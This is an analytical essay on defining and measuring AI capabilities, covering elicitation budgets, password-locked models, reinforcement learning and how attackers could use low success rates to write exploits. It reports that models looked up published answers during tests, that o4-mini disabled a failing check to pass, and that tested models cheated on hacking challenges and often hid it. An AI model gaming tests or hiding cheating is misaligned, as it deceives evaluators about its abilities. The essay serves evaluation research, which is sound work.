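Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of" the two numbers instead. If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57," the model again answers 57, but it gives the same answer when the tester replaces 23 with 24, because it is following the instruction and not adding. If the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, it may happen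 to answer 57, but the answer will probably change if the tester writes "plus" for the plus sign. With either of these prompts, a correct answer is not evidence that the model can add.

A model can try to do a task without ever succeeding. For example, a model whose sums are always one too low will give 56 for 23 + 34, however the tester words the question, and 57 for 24 + 34. It passes both parts of the test, so it is trying to add.

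Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol of five steps:

1. Fix an operationalisation and generate many test items.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every item through the model and record the output.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, check whether each output is an attempt at the task, and discard those that are not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the items it tries. Otherwise, conclude that it does not.

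Neither the definition nor the protocol refers to the developers' intentions or requires anyone to be interested in the result, although the ontologists' definition of capability requires such interest. If Claude Mythos Preview reliably writes exploits when it tries, it has that capability whether Anthropic aimed for it, foresaw it or worked to prevent it. A duplicate of the model that arose by chance would have it too. A model's history matters here only as evidence, such as whether the test items were in its training data.

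The test for trying works better for some abilities than for others. Harding and Sharadin note that in translation nearly any change to the input is relevant, because rewording a sentence can change its correct translation. They also accept that researchers can't always tell from behaviour alone which explanation is best, and may have to examine the model's internal workings.

A model rarely writes the same long output twice, so a tester comparing two exploits needs a standard for when they are equivalent, such as whether they use the same flaw. The tester could then rename the program's variables, which should make no difference, and repair the flaw, which should make the exploit fail. If the exploit still has its effect after the repair, the model achieved that effect in some other way.

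### Raw scores and conditional scores

Suppose a test of exploit writing has 200 items. The model tries on 150 of them and succeeds on 120. It refuses the other 50. Its raw score is 120/200, or 60 per cent, and its score on the items it tried is 120/150, or 80 per cent. The raw score is the product of how often the model tries and how often it succeeds when it does:

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

The raw score is useful for estimating what people will get from a company's product, if the test uses prompts like those real users write. The conditional score is more useful for deciding how carefully to protect the weights, because someone who stole them could retrain the model to stop refusing. To check whether its refusal training is working, a company can look at how often the model tries the task.

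Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human feedback usually makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks without making it worse at them. Suppose such training reduced the attempts in the example from 150 to 15, and 12 of those succeeded. The raw score would fall from 60 to 6 per cent, but the conditional score would still be 80 per cent.

The conditional score does not predict how the model would do if it attempted every item, since the items it refused may have been the hardest. If it would succeed on only 10 of the 50 items it refused, its score on all 200 would be 65 per cent. The evidence is also weaker when the model attempts few items, so 12 successes in 15 attempts is much weaker evidence than 120 in 150. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts.

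### Objections and rival definitions

Conditional analyses, which say that someone has an ability if they would succeed if they tried, have trouble with people who cannot try. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case in which training has worked so well that no prompt gets a model to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it *would* succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that the model have a real chance of taking some action that would lead to the result. Treating an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying does not avoid the difficulty. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that such theories inherit some of the conditional analysis's problems. The case matters less for present evaluations, because new prompts and further training can often get around refusals.

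"Able" also has a weaker sense, in which anyone who does something was able to do it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in this sense, but had no control over the result. Mandelkern points out that we tend to believe both that success proves ability and that ability requires control, and these beliefs conflict when someone succeeds by luck. Harding and Sharadin want the sense that excludes luck, but they allow that the weaker sense may matter when deciding where to deploy a model. If a model broke into a company's network by a fluke, the company would want to know, even if the model could never repeat it.

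Some definitions of capability don't consider whether the model is trying to succeed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This definition is easier to apply, and one odd failure has little effect on the result. But a model that refuses every request for an exploit also has a stable pattern of performance, so an evaluator using this definition could conclude that the model is unable to write exploits when it is only refusing to.

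Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. In their view, competence depends largely on how the model gets its answers. A model with a general method for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, but a model that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers is not, because it can't handle a sum missing from the table.

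Some critics complain that AI researchers use the distinction between competence and performance mostly to explain away successes and seldom to excuse failures. In one study they describe, researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The question had tested whether the models could make explicit judgements about grammar as well as whether they were sensitive to it. In another case, a small network had already developed a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered. A test of its behaviour could therefore miss a competence that examining its internal workings would reveal.

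Some scientists recommend a much stricter rule, which Rushing (2024) sets out in terms of probabilities in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a *cognitive* capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. The rule has some appeal for deception, if deceiving someone requires beliefs about what they think. It is less relevant to exploit writing, because a working exploit does the same damage whether or not the model understood it.

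### Low success rates and repeated attempts

A model that succeeds in only 5 per cent of its attempts is not reliable by ordinary standards. But if each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is about 0.92. Such a model may therefore be good enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

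A model that succeeds only occasionally can still be very useful to an attacker who can check its results easily, for example by running each exploit on a private copy of the target software. It is much less useful if it produces 50 laboratory protocols of which only two or three are sound, and testing each takes weeks of skilled work. Schwarz discusses a similar situation in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, the water is rising, and you can block only one shaft. You have what Schwarz calls the "effective" ability to save them, because you can block the right shaft, but you lack the "transparent" ability, because you don't know which shaft is the right one. An attacker who has a sound protocol among 50 but doesn't know which it is likewise has only the effective ability.

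Schwarz uses the miners case to argue against conditional analyses of ability. Suppose that if you tried to save the miners, you would happen to choose the right shaft, while Bob, in the same position, would choose the wrong one. On the simple conditional analysis, you can save the miners and Bob can't, although the only difference is an arbitrary preference. Two AI models might similarly differ only in which of two equally plausible guesses they make about a target. Harding and Sharadin partly avoid this problem by requiring success across many items, since neither guess will be right every time. The problem remains for an attack on a single target, unless the attacker can let each model guess twice.

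A failed attempt can also end the attack. If each failure on a live network has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then lock the attacker out, the chance of success within 50 attempts falls from 92 per cent to about 34 per cent. AISI's network simulation had no such penalty, so its results apply best to attackers who can practise unnoticed or whose targets are badly monitored.

The formula also assumes that 5 per cent is the chance of success on the attacker's particular target. If a model has a 5 per cent chance on each of 100 targets, 50 attempts at each would defeat about 92 of them on average. But a model that always succeeds on 5 targets and never on the other 95 would gain nothing from further attempts. Both models average 5 per cent, so an evaluator who wants to know how much repeated attempts would help must test each target several times and report the results for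 each one.

A small number of runs can easily miss a rare success. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, ten attempts will all fail about 60 per cent of the time. Even at a true rate of 26 per cent, all ten will fail about 5 per cent of the time. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, cites a study by Phuong and colleagues that used repeated trials. The highest scores in that study came from outputs that the models were unlikely to produce, which showed that the models could complete the tasks but would seldom do so.

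Harding and Sharadin give no figure for "reliable" and say the threshold depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, one situation where the model does so may be enough to cause concern. An evaluator could also treat the 50 attempts and the automatic check as background conditions, in which case the model succeeds 92 per cent of the time. UNIFORM still would not count as having the capability, because no attacker could make anything like 10^470 attempts. Either way, the evaluator should state how many attempts the threat scenario allows.

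### Memorised and borrowed answers

Suppose a model has memorised a published method for making a toxic chemical. It recites the method correctly when asked, but gives the same method when asked about a related chemical. By Harding and Sharadin's test, the model does not count as trying to plan a synthesis, and its correct answer is no evidence that it can plan one. The recited method might still help somebody make the chemical, especially if the method is hard to find elsewhere.

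Harding and Sharadin allow for such cases by distinguishing a general ability from one that exists only in a particular deployment. Kevin could do a good job for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has memorised, even if he could not judge an unfamiliar one. A memorised method could similarly count towards Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that a model meets the threshold for new kinds.

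When a model fails on slight variations of a task, critics often infer that it never had the ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the "Robustness Strategy" and compares the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The inference is reasonable in particular cases, but memorisation cannot explain everything that language models do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but also produce text that was not in it and have a limited capacity to memorise. They recommend testing with new material, as Carlini and colleagues did with Mythos Preview, and studying the mechanisms that produce the answers.

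A model can also pass a test by finding the answer during it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its earlier tests for such cases and published the results in late 2025. On a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 solved challenges three times by finding published solutions online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On 498 repair tasks on real software, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five of these tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic tests but did not properly solve the problem, in one case by disabling the check that was failing.

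These cases are rare, and five out of 498 would change a score by only one percentage point. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined for this tried to guess the secret string in at least one hacking challenge without solving the challenge, but none guessed correctly.

A success that came about the wrong way may still be evidence of a different ability. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until the server was overwhelmed. This is evidence that GPT-4o could knock out an unprotected server, which is also an attack, but not that it could exploit the flaw. An evaluator who follows the protocol and discards the output as a non-attempt should therefore check what else the model did.

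AISI reported similar behaviour in 2026. According to the news site CyberScoop, three OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all attempted to cheat when AISI tested them on hacking challenges. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators can't find out what a model was trying to do just by asking it. CAISI recommends reviewing the full record of each test, closing loopholes and making the rules clear.

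### What a user can do with a model

A person may be able to do something with a model that neither could do alone. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the model can complete the first two but always fails at the third. Someone who can do only the third stage can carry out the whole attack with the model's help. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish between what a model can do by itself and what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model, for example, even if the model can't create malware by itself. They leave the relation between these two kinds of ability for other work.

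Conversely, a model may be able to write a sound laboratory protocol for a user who doesn't have the manual skill to follow it. The biology studies that Musheno cites found clearer gains in writing protocols than in laboratory work, which fits this pattern.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues adopt Harding and Sharadin's separation of a model from its background conditions. They exclude from capability evaluation studies that measure a model's effects in real-world settings, which typically require human participants. This distinction is sensible, but a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 concerns how much a model helps people, so tests of the model alone cannot determine whether it has crossed that threshold.

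*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, offers a definition that could help connect the two. For one step X in a larger task, it defines capability as

Cap(X; a) = P(X succeeds | the tester puts the prerequisites of X in state a)

The tester can leave the model to work out the prerequisites, supply them correctly or supply false ones. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for 10 per cent of programs when it has to find the flaw itself, and for 70 per cent when the tester points out the flaw. The 10 per cent figure better indicates what the model would do alone, while the 70 per cent figure better indicates what an expert at finding flaws could do with it. Anthropic's Firefox test is closer to the second situation, because the testers supply the crashes.

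### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Inferring a capability from a successful test assumes that the test items represent the ability well, a property psychologists call construct validity. To find out how well language model benchmarks establish it, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers included a definition of what was being measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

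Bean and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed included items chosen because they were easy to obtain. They give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to calculate with, so a high score would not show that a model can handle harder ones. Hacking challenges from past competitions could have the same weakness if the organisers chose flaws that people can find in an afternoon.

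Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If one model scores 60 per cent on 200 independent items and another scores 66, the difference may be due to chance, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. A company could easily be wrong to treat such a difference as a real increase in danger, or a similar decrease as proof that its safeguards worked.

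The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people assessed. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, which include many dangerous-capability evaluations. Its figures therefore show how common these weaknesses are in academic benchmarks, and evaluators at AI companies may do better or worse.

One response is to combine many benchmarks. If models that do well on one mathematics test also do well on the others, a statistician can estimate a single underlying ability that explains this, much as psychologists do with intelligence tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main "ability" this method extracts is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities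 and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the factor that tracked size. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on how performance grows with scale.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks, as Mythos Preview did on the standard hacking tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the records of such tests still contain evidence about which models are more capable. In some subject areas, this evidence was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. Developers of closed models do not always release the full records, so outside evaluators may be unable to see the most useful parts.

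## Does an ability count if it appears only after better prompting, tools or further training?

A model that fails a test may pass it with a better prompt, tools or a little more training. If evaluators allow no such help, they will miss abilities that an attacker could quickly bring out. But if they allow unlimited further training, every ability the model could learn counts as one it already has, and calling something an ability reveals little about the model.

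### Having a skill and being able to acquire it

Aristotle distinguished a person who is able to learn grammar from one who knows it but isn't using it. An adult who has never studied French, for example, can learn to speak it but can't speak it now. The distinction is usually clear for people, because learning a language takes months. It is less clear for a model, because fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) can take minutes.

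One simple rule would count an ability if it appears without a change to the model's weights. Prompts and tools leave the weights unchanged, so on Harding and Sharadin's account they are only background conditions, and the model can do whatever it does with their help. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore, strictly speaking, produces a different model. The original would have only the ability to acquire the skill. But a prompt sometimes supplies an ability, and fine-tuning sometimes reveals one that was already there.

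*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts to define when a model has a capability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but a model given a French–English dictionary in the prompt should not be credited with knowing the words. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since somebody may later find a prompt that works. As the paper acknowledges, it also leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Anyone with access to the weights could exploit those abilities.

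Elicitation brings out an ability that a model already has, while creation gives it a new one. The two are hard to tell apart because in both cases the model fails before the intervention and succeeds after it.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for the moment when an ability arises during training. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, 2,048 of each. They then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. A model that can do this has learned to vary size and colour separately.

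The researchers tested copies of the models saved at different points in training. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. But from about 6,000 steps, every run could draw them when the researchers either asked for a stronger blue than usual or added the component that stood for "blue" directly to the model's internal activity.

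Neither method worked before that point, which is good evidence that the methods did not supply the ability. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into copies saved earlier in training. Copies from about the same point onward could then draw the right picture. Later training therefore seems mainly to have connected ordinary prompts to an ability the model already had. In another test, on photographs of faces, a model never learned to draw a woman in a hat on request, even after 2 million training steps, but it drew one when the researchers altered its internal activity.

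These models were small and their concepts very simple, so the result may not carry over to language models. An attacker who can only send prompts could not alter a model's internal activity, but could ask for a stronger blue, which requires only an unusual input. An evaluator who had tried only ordinary prompts would have concluded that some of these models could not do the task.

### How little training recovers a hidden ability

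When a real model fails a test, nobody knows for certain whether it has a hidden ability, so it is hard to judge how well an elicitation method works. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model's answers. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure how well the model did with the password.

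The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. When a model had both its programming and its mathematics locked, training on examples from one subject could also unlock the other, sometimes even when the two had different passwords.

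One example program cannot teach a model to program, so if training on one produces a large improvement, the model must have mostly had the ability already, even though its weights changed. A rule that treats any ability gained by changing the weights as new would give the wrong answer here. But if nobody had hidden the ability, the improvement alone would not show whether training had elicited it or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that both elicitation and teaching raise accuracy as the amount of data grows, and that standard measures such as accuracy and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate them. It proposes measuring how much generalisable information the training data add to the model.

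The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many examples they used. They note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model. The problem will be worst for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples of them.

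Sometimes an evaluator can't produce good answers but can recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by having the locked model generate 640 answers, fine-tuning it on the best 64, and repeating the process 50 times. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked less well for mathematics, because the model had learned to imitate such poor answers that it produced few correct ones to reward. Failing to elicit an ability this way is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

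Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those hidden behind a password. The researchers had first trained most of their models to be especially good at the task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. Adding a password rule may also change a model only superficially. To check this second possibility, they trained tiny models from scratch with the password rule in place. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data, though still not much.

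### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A larger dispute is whether reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic check adds abilities to a model or only makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. If it only improves reliability, evaluators can estimate what such training would bring out by giving the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) many attempts at each problem. This method would miss any abilities that the training adds.

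Researchers usually compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance on each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 60 per cent chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 on average and the trained model 42. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly all 100 and the trained model only 70.

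Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt, but lowered it with 256 attempts.

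On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from the written solutions of a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

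Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. A base model given hundreds of attempts may well reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, using another AI model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

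Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in one set, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Passing a set of programming tests by luck is also very hard, and the base models caught up there too. But the hand checks covered few problems. Wen and colleagues also point to another team's model that kept its lead over its base model at up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

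It is difficult to know what a real model had already learned in pre-training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle with known rules. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". In pre-training, the model saw only single steps of this kind. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one particular symbol, and it earned a reward only if it ended on that symbol. On the harder problems, the single-step route was too long to fit in the space allowed, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

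Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved only 17.5 per cent of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, and later combined them into shortcuts that it reused on other problems. This depended on pre-training, since a model that had seen a similar share of reduction steps, but less often one after another, did not develop the shortcuts reliably.

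The researchers then ran a similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 cases, although nobody had shown it that shortcut or required it during training.

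These results show that reinforcement learning can do more than make complete solutions more frequent. But whether training created an ability or made an existing one more efficient depends partly on how much space the evaluator allows. The starting Qwen model solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solution fitted within the space limit, so with more space it might have solved many of the harder ones slowly.

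Other studies from 2026 suggest that the effect depends on the starting model and the task. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Being able to solve each part separately was not enough. This fits *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which found gains at 128 attempts only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *KARL* (2026) reports that after a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, the model at least partly solved 37.2 per cent of previously unsolved prompts. The earlier model may have been able to solve some of these with more attempts.

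New evidence also supports the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that most of the internal changes concerned formatting, and that directly adjusting those internal features recovered around 80 per cent of the gain. The evidence in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is thin, although the paper calls its result "decisive". At 64 attempts, the trained model's success rate was 0.633 and the base model's was 0.667, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

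Training probably both brings out abilities a model already has and adds new ones. It seems most likely to add something when a task, such as writing an exploit, requires a long chain of steps that the model can already perform separately. An evaluator who gives a base model 1,000 attempts therefore gets a useful estimate of what reinforcement learning could easily bring out, but not an upper limit on what the model could do after training.

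### Why the line depends on a budget

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how training can make a rare behaviour common without creating it. When reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its base version, the ideal result gives each response y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is its probability in the base model, R(y) is its reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the base. Suppose correct answers earn 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the base model was correct once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model would be correct about 96 per cent of the time. If the base model was correct once in a billion attempts, the trained model would still succeed only about once in 45,000. In practice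 it would probably not improve at all, since training would never come across a correct answer to reward.

Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can practically produce its "accessible support". Training that makes these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that makes new ones accessible is creation. Reinforcement learning can do either, and so can fine-tuning on examples, depending on where the examples come from. Creation usually needs something extra, such as a search method that preserves promising partial solutions, a tool, or new information.

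Which abilities are accessible depends on how people use the model and how much computing power they have, as Li and Liu emphasise. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach of someone who can make 100,000 attempts and check the results, but not of someone who can make only 100. Evaluators therefore have to specify a budget to say whether a model already "had" an ability before further training.

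### Choosing the budget to match the actor

For a dangerous ability, the obvious budget is whatever the people in the threat scenario could spend. One can then define a model's ability at a task, relative to a budget B, as

the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model without spending more than B.

The budget B includes data, computing, expertise and tools. With almost no budget, a model's ability is roughly its default performance, and with an unlimited budget it includes everything the model could learn. Evaluators can't try every method, so their results are only a lower limit on what the model can do within B. But under this definition they don't have to decide whether they elicited an ability or created it. A criminal group with the resources to train a model to produce a working exploit would have the exploit either way.

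AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, sets out a checklist for its researchers. They must set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the material they use for elicitation. They must also fix obvious failures and try the prompting techniques and tools that might help. They report failures as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques like these improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

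The protocol also uses elicitation to model different attackers. AISI notes that attackers differ in how well they can apply the techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing they can afford. For an evaluation of exploit writing, an evaluator might set budgets like these:

| Actor | Access and tools | Expertise and data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Public product with its safeguards | Can't judge or repair the output | A few attempts |
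| Skilled criminal group | Product plus its own software tools | Can recognise and repair faulty exploits | Thousands of attempts |
| State that has stolen the weights | Weights, so it can fine-tune the model | Can write expert examples | Large training runs |

A model could easily lack the ability with the amateur's budget but have it with the other two, and a single score would hide that difference. The budget can also be too generous. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on examples by experts, which the amateur doesn't have, the result is weak evidence of what the amateur could do.

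Some companies have adopted the principle. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the company to scale its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models. The paper praises this requirement but notes that the framework does not specify those resources. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar duty. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a table of elicitation methods reported by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute found no mention of such methods by five other developers.

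Other people can't interpret a result without knowing how the testers elicited it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits this information is really a claim about "a testing configuration". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators who refine their methods to document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It warns that elicitation can also produce overestimates if evaluators fit their methods too closely to the test. Keeping a separate set of test items unused until the method is final would reduce that risk.

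Evaluators should also report the result before fine-tuning and the number of examples they used. If a model succeeds after four examples, its original training probably produced most of the ability. If the model needs 100,000, the evaluators' fine-tuning may have produced the ability, and calling it an unintended ability of the developer's model would be misleading. Evaluators could also give a weaker, freely available model the same training. If that model does equally well, the new model adds little to what attackers can already do.

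### How the budget changes a classification

AISI's *More compute, more capability* tests the same models with different token budgets per task. It estimates each model's "80 per cent time horizon" for cyber tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable recent models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

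Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person eight hours. The same model would be well below this threshold on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one. The budget would also affect forecasts. For models released over the past year, time horizons rose about 60 per cent more steeply with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra computation.

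Small token budgets are especially likely to hide success on long tasks. In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, no model reached full takeover with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test capped at 10 million. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens and found that its performance was still improving at that point, so even those tests did not reach its limit.

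More compute does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute is most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. Failure is much better evidence of inability when performance has levelled off than when the model ran out of tokens. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which evaluators can distinguish the two cases.

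The right token budget for a given actor also changes over time. As the price per token falls, a small criminal group will be able to buy a number of tokens that only a large organisation can afford now. The group may then be able to do something with a model that it could not do when evaluators first tested the model, even if the weights are the same.

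## Can experiments tell a trained-for ability from a by-product?

To find out how a model came to have an ability, researchers can ask its developer or run experiments. They can retrain the model without some of its data, compare models of different sizes, or trace an output back to the training examples behind it.

### Removing text and training again

The most direct test is to train a second model without the text that might have taught the ability. If the ability was a by-product of something else, the second model should still have it.

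Google's 540-billion-weight model PaLM could translate between many languages although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for an explanation in its 780 billion tokens of training data. They used software to find passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages, then searched these passages for sentences that translated each other. Only 0.34 per cent of all passages contained such a pair, but those passages yielded more than 30 million pairs. The pairs were also good enough to train a conventional translation system. Trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, it scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one, compared with 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

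Finding translations in the data does not prove that PaLM learned from them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on samples of the same data with and without the translations. The translations made up 0.5 per cent of the sample, and when they were removed, other bilingual text replaced them. Without the translations, the smaller model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while the larger model's fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. When the prompt included five example translations, the smaller model's score fell from 14.8 to 8.9 and the larger model's from 30.4 to 27.4.

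The larger model still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt after the researchers removed all the text that their software recognised as non-English. The software probably missed some foreign text, and a larger model may make better use of it. The larger model may also rely on similarities between languages, since the remaining ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size, so it is unclear how much of PaLM's own ability came from the translations. Briakou and colleagues also didn't test whether the removal harmed the models' other abilities.

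In a later experiment, Shao, Tang and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English and one other language (*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). Removing the documents that mixed the two languages, about 2 per cent of the total, cut the average translation score (BLEU) from 22.3 to 9.8. But scores on reasoning and language understanding changed by at most 4 per cent, and scores for answering questions about a passage in another language fell by 10 per cent on average.

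Shao and colleagues then restored the documents in which one language translated the other. These were only 14 per cent of the mixed documents, but restoring them raised the score to 20.2. Restoring documents that merely switched between languages, which were 72 per cent of the mixed documents, raised it to only 12.4. This is strong evidence that translation in these models depended mainly on translated text, while most of the ability to understand both languages did not. PaLM's ability to translate was therefore unintended, but it was probably not a pure by-product of training, because it helped to predict some of the text.

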